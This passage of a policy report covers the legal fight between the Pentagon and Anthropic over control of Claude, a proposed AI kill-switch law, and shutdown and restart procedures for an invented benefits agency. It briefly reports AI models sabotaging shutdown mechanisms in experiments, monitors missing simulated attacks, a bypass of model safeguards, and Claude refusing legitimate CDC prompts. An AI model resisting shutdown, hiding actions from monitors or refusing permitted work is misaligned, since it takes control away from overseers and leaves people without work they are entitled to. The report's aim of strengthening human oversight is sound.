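### What the Pentagon and Anthropic said about control

The February order grew out of a contract dispute. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

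The department objected to a private company having such a say. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without the restrictions. A government can therefore threaten to forbid a supplier from stopping a model, as well as to order it to stop one.

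Anthropic refused, and the department made the designation in early March. In the supporting memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael made several claims about what the company could do to a model already in use.

| The department's claim | Anthropic's evidence or answer | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation | It has no access to the installed copy and cannot change it or shut it down | The government stopped relying on it |
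| The model could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data | An installed model is static; changing it means replacing it with a newly trained one | The California court found nothing in the record to explain why testing would miss drift |
| Anthropic could supply a "poisoned" new version | Cloud providers and the department test each version before approving it | It became the government's main argument |
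| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | It wanted only its two contractual limits | The California court found no evidence of any other restriction |

The last claim had some basis. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Such a requirement is a prior approval rule, and in a fast-moving operation it has the drawbacks described earlier. But the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

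A supplier can also restrict a model through training, before anyone installs it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards weren't designed for an agency that studies disease. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. The invented agency could have a similar problem if claimants' files describe drug use or violence, so it should include such files when it tests a new version.

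### Two courts and two definitions

The California case concerned a 2010 defence procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this definition covers hidden acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the department had not properly considered less intrusive measures. Everyone accepted that the department could choose another vendor.

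A second designation rested on a 2018 law. Anthropic challenged it, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law's definition includes "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority relied on Anthropic's account of the restrictions it builds into Claude, on past refusals of government requests, and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

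The majority could uphold the designation without finding that Anthropic had a bad motive. Huamani reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger the law was written for.

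By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority still took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (quoted in Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

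On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

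The department's best argument is that a buyer can't make plans that depend on a vendor who may object halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Lin replied that many software vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update, so the risk isn't unique to Anthropic.

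A civilian agency faces a risk from the next version whichever company supplies it, and can reduce that risk by testing each version and keeping the right to refuse it. Disagreements about permitted uses are better settled before the contract starts, because neither testing nor hosting will resolve them.

### Giving governments a statutory switch

After the June episode, even some critics of the directive wanted clearer powers. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained of a "total lack of rules" for turning off such a model. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he also argues that the models may do more for safety when people can use them.

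The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set some rules for AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. The rules would apply only if the company also offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover a benefits agency, but it might cover the company behind the agency's model.

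Companies within the limits would have to keep the ability to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graded framework that includes slowing a system, disabling one capability, and moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

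The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident, none of which includes structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
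- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify the halt by audit or inspection, a step the EU's AI Act does not require. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other breaches up to $2 million a day.

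Lisa Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Such worries help explain the appeal of a government switch. Lieu's bill closes one of the gaps Klaassen and Frazier found in lawmakers' proposals by naming the Secretary as the person who would use the switch. It does not specify what to shut off and requires only that the action be proportionate.

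The bill is least clear about when the Secretary may act. Three of the incidents are fairly specific, but a loss-of-control scenario can include a system that disobeys its operator in any "high-stakes context". An AI agent that suspends benefits against the agency's rules might qualify. The Secretary could then order the supplier to act because of a fault in one customer's service. Since the supplier must be able to suspend a single account, the order could at least be narrow.

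Public bodies that depend on a model would get little protection. The Secretary would not have to consult them before issuing an emergency order, and they would hear of it only afterwards. Only the company could ask for reconsideration or go to court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order. A better version would require the Secretary to ask which essential services use the model and let those services apply for a temporary exemption.

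The bill would probably not have authorised the June directive, because a user getting round a model's safeguards does not easily fit any of the four incidents. But the bill doesn't limit export controls, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter again.

In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This procedure gives a provider more chance to object than the June directive did, but Article 93 doesn't guarantee advance notice to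 a benefits agency that uses the model.

### Terms to seek in the contract

A contract can settle how a supplier behaves when it has a choice, but it can't make the supplier defy the law. The terms below are suggestions for the invented agency, and the times are starting points for negotiation.

| Subject | What the agency should ask for | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six months before a planned withdrawal; in an emergency, a call to the agency's night number before the cut-off if possible and within 15 minutes after it in any case | A government order may leave no time for a warning |
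| Reasons | Within 24 hours, a statement of whether the cause is an order, a security flaw, a breach of contract or a technical fault, and whether other customers are affected | The order may be secret |
| Narrow halts | The ability to suspend one account or function, and a duty to use the narrowest halt that meets the need | The supplier may not have time to separate customers |
| Continuity | Access to the previous version, help with moving to another supplier, and continued access to records | A ban may cover every version |
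| Remote changes | No change to the model, its restrictions or its settings until the agency has tested it, with a right to stay on the present version for a fixed period | Urgent security repairs need an exception, with immediate notice |
| Permitted uses | A written list, with a process for disputes during which the service continues | The supplier may insist on some absolute limits |
| Stops at the agency's request | A halt within 15 minutes of a verified request, and confirmation that it worked | Instructions already sent to other systems still take effect |

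If the agency's contract is with the firm that built the agent, that firm must obtain matching terms from the company that provides the model. Otherwise the firm may promise the agency six months' notice but receive none itself. Large model companies may refuse to negotiate with a single agency, but a central purchasing body has more to offer them.

The most valuable protection is a substitute model that the agency has already tested, and the right substitute depends on which cut-off the agency fears. An older model from the same supplier would have kept a service going in June, when Anthropic's other models remained available. It would not have helped a federal agency in February, because the President's directive covered all the company's products. A European agency that worries about American export controls needs a model that an order to an American supplier cannot cut off, such as one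 it has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

The invented agency can use the backlog costs given earlier to estimate what a substitute is worth. With no extra staff, the total cost grows roughly with the square of the time the system is off.

| Length of the stoppage | Claims waiting at the end | Total cost, euros |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3,600 | 45,000 |
| 24 hours | 21,600 | 1.35 million |
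| 72 hours | 64,800 | 11.8 million |
| 14 days | 302,400 | 255 million |

If the agency could switch to a tested substitute in four hours but would need 72 hours to set up an untested one, preparation would save about 11.8 million euros per cut-off. At 200,000 euros a year, preparation would pay for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off was above 1.7%. If the agency could set up an untested model within 24 hours, the chance would have to exceed about 15%. An agency therefore needs to find out how long switching without preparation would take, and the only reliable way is to try it.

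The substitute doesn't have to be as good as the original. Each wrongful suspension costs 150 euros, so 30 extra ones an hour would cost as much as the first hour of a stoppage. The original agent normally makes 12 an hour, so a substitute that made fewer than 42 in 1,200 decisions, or 3.5%, would cost less than that first hour without a model. The agency could reduce the harm further by not letting the substitute suspend payments until staff had checked its work.

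To test the substitute, the model steward could run 1,200 old claims through it each month and compare its decisions with the correct ones. The agency should also do real work with it for an hour every few months, because a test on old claims won't reveal an expired password or a supplier's limit of 200 requests an hour for new customers.

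## Stopping safely, keeping the service going and deciding who may restart

A substitute model can take over only after staff have stopped the faulty agent. A careless stop can leave payments frozen halfway through a check or destroy the records that would explain the fault.

### Why the order of the steps matters

An abrupt shutdown at an industrial plant can release toxic gas. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so engineers write the shutdown sequence in advance and trained operators carry it out. Even when an American court halts work at a dangerous site, it cannot bar the people needed to shut the operation down safely.

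The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 similarly distinguishes between a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, and a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power.

The benefits agent needs both kinds of stop. Every further suspension may harm somebody, so the agency should immediately remove the agent's power to suspend, as in category 0. For the agent's other work, category 1 is usually better, because letting it finish the current claim takes a few seconds and avoids leaving a record half-changed. But if the security officer suspects an intruder, everything should stop immediately, and staff can repair any half-changed records later.

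| Step | Who acts at the invented agency | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the order is genuine | Whoever receives it | A stranger can halt the service |
| 2. Choose the smallest halt that will end the harm | Whoever orders the stop | The halt may take down the fallback too |
| 3. Cut off the agent's tools | Duty operator, with a prepared control | The program carries out instructions it already holds |
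| 4. Halt the model, if the tools aren't enough | Security officer or administrator, through the supplier | The model keeps producing output that another program might use |
| 5. Hold or cancel queued actions | Technicians | Suspensions and letters go out after the halt |
| 6. Copy the records | Technicians | A repair overwrites the evidence |
| 7. Start the fallback | Fallback team | Every claim waits |
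| 8. Confirm that everything has stopped | Model steward | A second copy may still be running |
| 9. Repair the effects | Payments staff | Claimants stay without money |

Some of these steps overlap. Technicians should start copying records as soon as the tools are off, and must finish before anyone restarts a server. The fallback team needs a warning before a broad halt, since it may have to open the office's paper files.

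Some commercial products now offer graded stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

The tools are the best thing to cut off first, but doing so can leave a task half-finished. If the program has frozen a payment while it checks a claim, and technicians then revoke its credentials, it can no longer release the payment. Technicians need their own way to find and release such payments.

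A kill switch must cut the model off, because the model may not obey an instruction to stop. Perez cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, but resistance to shutdown was still about 16% on a benchmark of more realistic situations, which is far too high to rely on an instruction.

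Queued actions are easier to deal with if the agency builds in a delay. Perez proposes that the law require an interval before some actions become irreversible, such as a transfer held before settlement or a deletion that staff can still undo. The invented agency could print its suspension letters only at the end of the day, which would give staff hours to withdraw them. Delaying emergency payments would be harmful, so those should go out immediately.

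To confirm the halt, the steward should check the payment system's own records, not the agent's dashboard. A second AI monitor isn't enough either. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, according to Axios. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

If no confirmation arrives, staff should assume the agent is still running. London's Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule in 1898. Its crews put small explosive charges on the track to warn the next train, and a driver who heard one and then saw no further signal had to assume there was danger.

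### Making sure a stopped system stays stopped

In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, and the air brakes then lost pressure because the locomotive was no longer running. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

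Perez points out that regulators responded with rules on holding a stopped train in place. Canada's transport department, for example, ordered railways to remove the reverser, a control handle, from unattended locomotives.

Routine maintenance can also restart a stopped AI agent, even when nobody makes a mistake. A technician on the next shift might renew expired credentials, or an overnight program might restart every service that isn't responding. The agency should switch off these routines for the agent and put a notice on the console naming the person who stopped it. Only people with restart authority should hold the new credentials that a restart requires.

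### Checking who gave the order

A false stop order can deny the public a service, and people do misuse similar controls on trains. Greater Anglia, an English rail operator, recorded 219 malicious activations of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop and that the stop override every other function. This works because the person has to be standing at the machine. An order to stop an AI agent may come by telephone or message from anywhere, so it needs the two checks described earlier, on the sender's identity and authority.

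For the agency's own staff, the control can do both checks, because the operator logged in at the start of the shift and the software can check the authority table for the halts that operator may order. Anyone who receives an order by telephone should call back on a number from the agency's own list. Perez adds that the agent must have no part in these checks and no way to disable the mechanism that enforces the order.

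These checks shouldn't slow a necessary stop. An operator who can't verify an order doesn't have to obey it, but can treat it as a tip, review some of the agent's recent decisions and stop it on their own authority. A restart order should get a stricter check, with no exception for urgency, because a forged one could put a faulty agent back into service.

### Keeping a minimum service going

The fallback can provide less than the normal service. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should be legally required to maintain a defined minimum level of service during an AI-related interruption, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. He found that existing American continuity rules for health records, electricity and banking don't require organisations to be able to deliver their services without AI.

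The invented agency's staff can't handle every claim, so the agency should decide beforehand which ones come first. It could, for example, start with new claims from people with no other income, then move to payments due that day. If staff work through claims in order of arrival, a person with no income may wait behind hundreds of people reporting a change of address. Somebody also has to be able to pick out the urgent claims without the agent's help.

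Staff also need the records. Perez recommends keeping copies of essential records offline, where the agent can't alter them, and regularly testing that they can be restored. Such plans are often missing. In December 2025 the Auditor General of New South Wales found that the state's local health districts lacked adequate plans for cyber incidents, including plans for keeping services going, and could not show that they were prepared (quoted in barnoldlaw's *Security*, 2026).

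### Why restarting needs more evidence and more people

While the faulty agent is running, each minute spent gathering evidence costs the invented agency 720 euros. Once the agent is off, a minute costs 75 euros in the first hour and 300 euros in the fourth. The agency can therefore take much more care over restarting the agent than over stopping it, at least for the first several hours.

Restarting also requires more evidence than stopping. Forty files were enough to detect a fault that made a quarter of decisions wrong. But suppose a partial repair leaves 3% of decisions wrong, three times the normal rate. About two times in three, a sample of 40 would contain no more than one error, so the agent would appear to be working normally. In 1,200 decisions, the same fault would produce about 36 errors instead of the normal 12, which would rarely happen by chance. The steward can run 1,200 old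 claims through the repaired agent, but should pair them with the current data, because last month's records won't reveal a fault introduced by last night's update.

Restarting the agent should also require more people to agree than stopping it. Suppose a repair has failed, and each of three people independently has a 30% chance of missing the fault. If any one of them may restart the agent, the fault returns 66% of the time. If two must agree, it returns 22% of the time, and if all three must, only 3%. It is safer to let one worried person stop the agent or keep it off, so unanimity is the best rule for restarting it even though it was the worst for stopping it.

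Requiring unanimity means that one mistaken objection can hold up a good repair, which would happen about 6% of the time. If one repair in five fails, a failed repair runs for four hours, and a needless delay lasts an hour at the fourth-hour rate, unanimity costs about 1,780 euros per restart, compared with about 7,480 euros for two-of-three voting. This advantage disappears if all three people only read the same test report, so at least one of them should personally choose some decisions and check them.

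### Who should decide

The model steward who repaired the agent shouldn't certify the repair. The steward knows the most about it and should present the evidence, but has already concluded that the repair works. The supplier shouldn't certify it either, nor should anyone whose bonus depends on how many claims the agency clears.

The administrator also has a stake in restarting, since they are responsible for the backlog. Excluding them would be impractical because somebody has to answer for the service. Their bias does little harm under a unanimity rule, since an overeager administrator still needs the other two signatures. An overcautious security officer is the greater danger, because one refusal keeps the agent off.

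The invented agency adds an independent checker, a senior caseworker from outside the steward's team who knows the benefit rules.

| What starts again | Who must agree | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after a false alarm | Duty operator and one other holder of stop authority | A harmless explanation for the signal, and a normal sample of 40 decisions |
| Claims decisions, after a real fault | Independent checker, security officer and administrator | A known cause, a normal result on 1,200 old claims, and no unexplained use of the agent's credentials |
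| The power to suspend payments, after a real fault | The same three | A full working day in which staff check every suspension the agent proposes |
| Anything an oversight body has stopped | The same three, and whoever the order names | The proof that the order requires |

The person who ordered the halt doesn't have to consent to the restart, because requiring their consent could let a nervous operator keep the agent off indefinitely. But the others deciding on the restart must answer that person's objections in writing.

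If the administrator wants to restart the agent and the security officer refuses, it stays off for now. The officer may object only on security grounds and must state what evidence would settle the matter. The objection lasts four hours. After that, a named official in the parent ministry, who runs neither the benefits service nor its security, has two hours to decide. In the meantime, the administrator and the officer should look for a more limited restart that both can accept, such as running a clean copy of the program with new credentials and no access to old files.

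Each hour of stoppage does the agency more harm than the last, so the halt is limited to four hours, even though that may seem short for investigating an intrusion. If the investigation needs longer, the ministry's official can extend the halt after hearing both sides.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, described earlier, ended with a staged return to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited flights on 13 March 2019, except that aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. It lifted the prohibition on 18 November 2020, 616 days later.

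The fault lay in an automated flight-control system and in how it interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. According to Perez, returning the aircraft to service required a software change, new training, a regulatory review and recertification. Each aircraft also had to receive the specified corrections before its next flight. The FAA had used the same approach in 2013, when it required every Boeing 787 to have its battery system modified by an approved method before flying again.

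A benefits agency can apply the same condition that was set for each aircraft. If several regional offices run their own copies of an agent, each copy should stay off until somebody has confirmed that it has the repair. The agency doesn't need to wait 20 months, because it can test 1,200 decisions in about an hour without putting anyone at risk, which is impossible with an aircraft. Anthropic's Fable 5 model also returned in stages after the company had trained a filter against the demonstrated bypass, and that took less than three weeks.

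The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, and it was the last of the main aviation regulators to ground it, two days after China and one day after Europe. The delay is a reason to include someone on the restart panel who had no part in approving the AI system, though it doesn't prove that the earlier approval influenced the FAA.

An agency may also avoid the need for a restart by restricting a system instead of stopping it fully. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature by sending them a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. A benefits agency does something similar when it removes only its AI system's power to suspend benefits.

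### One morning at the invented agency

In this timeline, the agent makes 20 decisions a minute, and from 9:00 five of every 20 are wrongful suspensions. The backlog grows by 900 claims an hour once the agent loses all access.

| Time | What happens | Who acts | Claims waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A data update from the night before makes the agent misread claimants' earnings | Nobody notices | 0 |
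| 9:20 | The call centre reports odd complaints, and the steward starts checking 40 files | Duty operator, model steward | 0 |
| 9:28 | Ten of the 40 are wrongful suspensions, so the operator removes the power to suspend | Duty operator, alone | 0 |
| 9:31 | Technicians hold the day's letters, cancel queued suspensions and copy the logs | Technicians | 0 |
| 9:34 | The payment system's records show no new suspensions | Model steward | 0 |
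| 9:40 | An unfamiliar server has used the agent's credentials overnight, so the officer removes all access | Security officer, alone | 0 |
| 9:50 | Staff restore every payment the agent has suspended since 9:00 | Payments staff | 150 |
| 10:00 | The administrator hears of both halts and approves overtime | Duty operator, administrator | 300 |
| 11:10 | The steward finds the cause and prepares a repair, keeping a copy of the faulty version | Model steward | 1,350 |
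| 11:40 | The administrator asks to restart, and the security officer refuses | Administrator, security officer | 1,800 |
| 12:20 | The server turns out to belong to the contractor that loads the data; the repaired agent makes 13 errors in 1,200 old claims | Security officer, independent checker | 2,400 |
| 12:40 | The agent restarts at half speed, without the power to suspend | Checker, security officer and administrator | 2,700 |
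| 13:40 | A new sample is normal, and the agent returns to full speed | The same three | About 3,070 |

In the 28 minutes before the first halt, the agent suspended payments to 200 people, 140 of them wrongly. Staff restored all 200 payments before checking which suspensions were correct. This is the right order, because the agency can recover a few days' overpayment from 60 people more easily than it can make up for 140 missed rent payments. Staff then need about 40 minutes to check the 200 files. They also have to tell any other office that received the wrong information, such as a housing department that cuts its own support when a benefit stops.

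The steward's check took eight minutes. An agency should also set a time limit on such checks, after which the operator stops the agent anyway. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. At the invented agency, where 5% of signals are real, a 30-minute wait costs an average of 1,080 euros per signal. A ten-minute wait would cost 360 euros and still leave time for the sample.

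The disagreement at 11:40 was reasonable on both sides. The steward had found a cause for the bad decisions, but it didn't explain the unfamiliar server. If the administrator had been able to restart the agent alone, the agency might have given an intruder access to claimants' files. There turned out to be no intruder, and the three hours without the agent cost 27,000 euros, more than the 21,000 euros needed to correct the wrongful suspensions. The security officer's halt was still justified by what the officer knew at the time. The expensive mistake happened much earlier, when nobody recorded which servers were allowed to use the agent's credentials. With that list, the officer could have ruled out the server as a sign of an attack within minutes.

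After the restart, the agent can only keep up with new claims, even at full speed, so the staff have to clear the backlog. They also have to check about 140 proposed suspensions an hour, which leaves them time for about 160 waiting claims an hour. Clearing all 3,070 will take roughly nineteen hours of work, more than six times as long as the stop. An agency should include this time when it estimates the cost of a stop, and arrange the overtime on the first day.

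The power to suspend stays off until staff have checked a full working day of proposals.

### How ready organisations are

A poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields, suggests that few organisations could follow such a timetable. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for doing so. Another ISACA release on the same poll reports that 32% thought they could halt a system within an hour, while 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA also reports that only 12% had a documented process that their organisation regularly tested.

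Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of more than 200 technology executives in the US government. Only 29% had documented kill-switch procedures, and 44% had clauses on liability or responsibility in their contracts with AI suppliers. Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), the survey's summary, reports that 84% had documented rules for escalating problems but only 8% had a defined framework for responding to incidents. Many agencies apparently know whom to tell about a fault but have not decided what that person should do.

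The government figures warrant some caution. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing AI agents, sponsored the survey. Only 15% of the agencies had fully or partly put agents into use, so some of those without a procedure may have had no agents to stop. Both surveys also record what people believe about their employers, and neither measured how long a halt takes.

The Audit Office of New South Wales reported in 2026 that agencies did not consistently register all their uses of AI. Only one of the ten agencies audited had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* (2026). An agency can't prepare a way to stop a system it hasn't registered, and without contract terms covering AI, it may have no right to demand one from the supplier.

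### What to rehearse and what to time

A drill should use a test copy of the agent wherever possible, but at least once a year the agency should halt the real agent during a quiet hour. Otherwise it won't find out if a control works only on the test system.

| Drill | Start the clock when | Stop the clock when |
|---|---|---|
| Halt by the night operator, without warning | Wrong decisions appear on the screen | The payment system rejects an instruction from the agent |
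| Alert to the security officer's deputy | The operator presses the control | The deputy acknowledges the alert |
| Halt by the supplier | The agency makes the call | The model rejects a request |
| Fallback | The agent stops | Staff reach 300 claims an hour |
| A false order to stop or restart | The order arrives | The recipient refuses it and reports it |
| Restart | The steward presents a repair | The three people have decided |

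The first drill should include the time the operator takes to notice and decide. Some drills should involve other organisations. Canada's Auditor General found that poor coordination between three federal bodies delayed the response to a major cyber attack on a department by seven days. Throughout that time the attacker had access to public servants' personal information, according to the Government of Canada's *Gaps exist in the federal government’s approach to defending against cyber security threats* (2025).

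### Signs that the authority exists only on paper

An auditor can check whether the agency is able to stop the agent at night by phoning at 3 a.m. and asking who may stop it. In practice nobody has that authority if the person who answers has to look up the deputy's name, or finds the name of someone who has left the agency.

The auditor should next ask for the record of the last test, including its date, its times and anything that went wrong. The auditor should be suspicious of a record that lists no problems, because a first drill almost always turns up a wrong phone number or an expired password.

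Account revocation needs a direct test. The auditor can ask a technician to revoke the test agent's credentials and then try to use them. Public bodies often fail at the simpler task of removing people's access. According to the Western Standard, Ontario's Auditor General found that 43 former employees of the office that enforces family support payments could still get into confidential databases. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* reports that an earlier audit in New South Wales found five agencies had been slow to deactivate access. An agency that overlooks a departed employee's account may well overlook a second set of credentials used by its AI agent.

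Fear of blame is harder to detect. At the invented agency, slightly more than half of all stops should turn out to be unnecessary, so a year without a false stop may reflect fear rather than good judgement. The auditor should talk to duty operators without their managers present and ask what happened to the last person who stopped the agent unnecessarily. If the operators describe a reprimand, or a colleague who no longer gets that shift, the promise not to punish honest mistakes has failed, and the next operator will probably wait for permission before stopping the agent.
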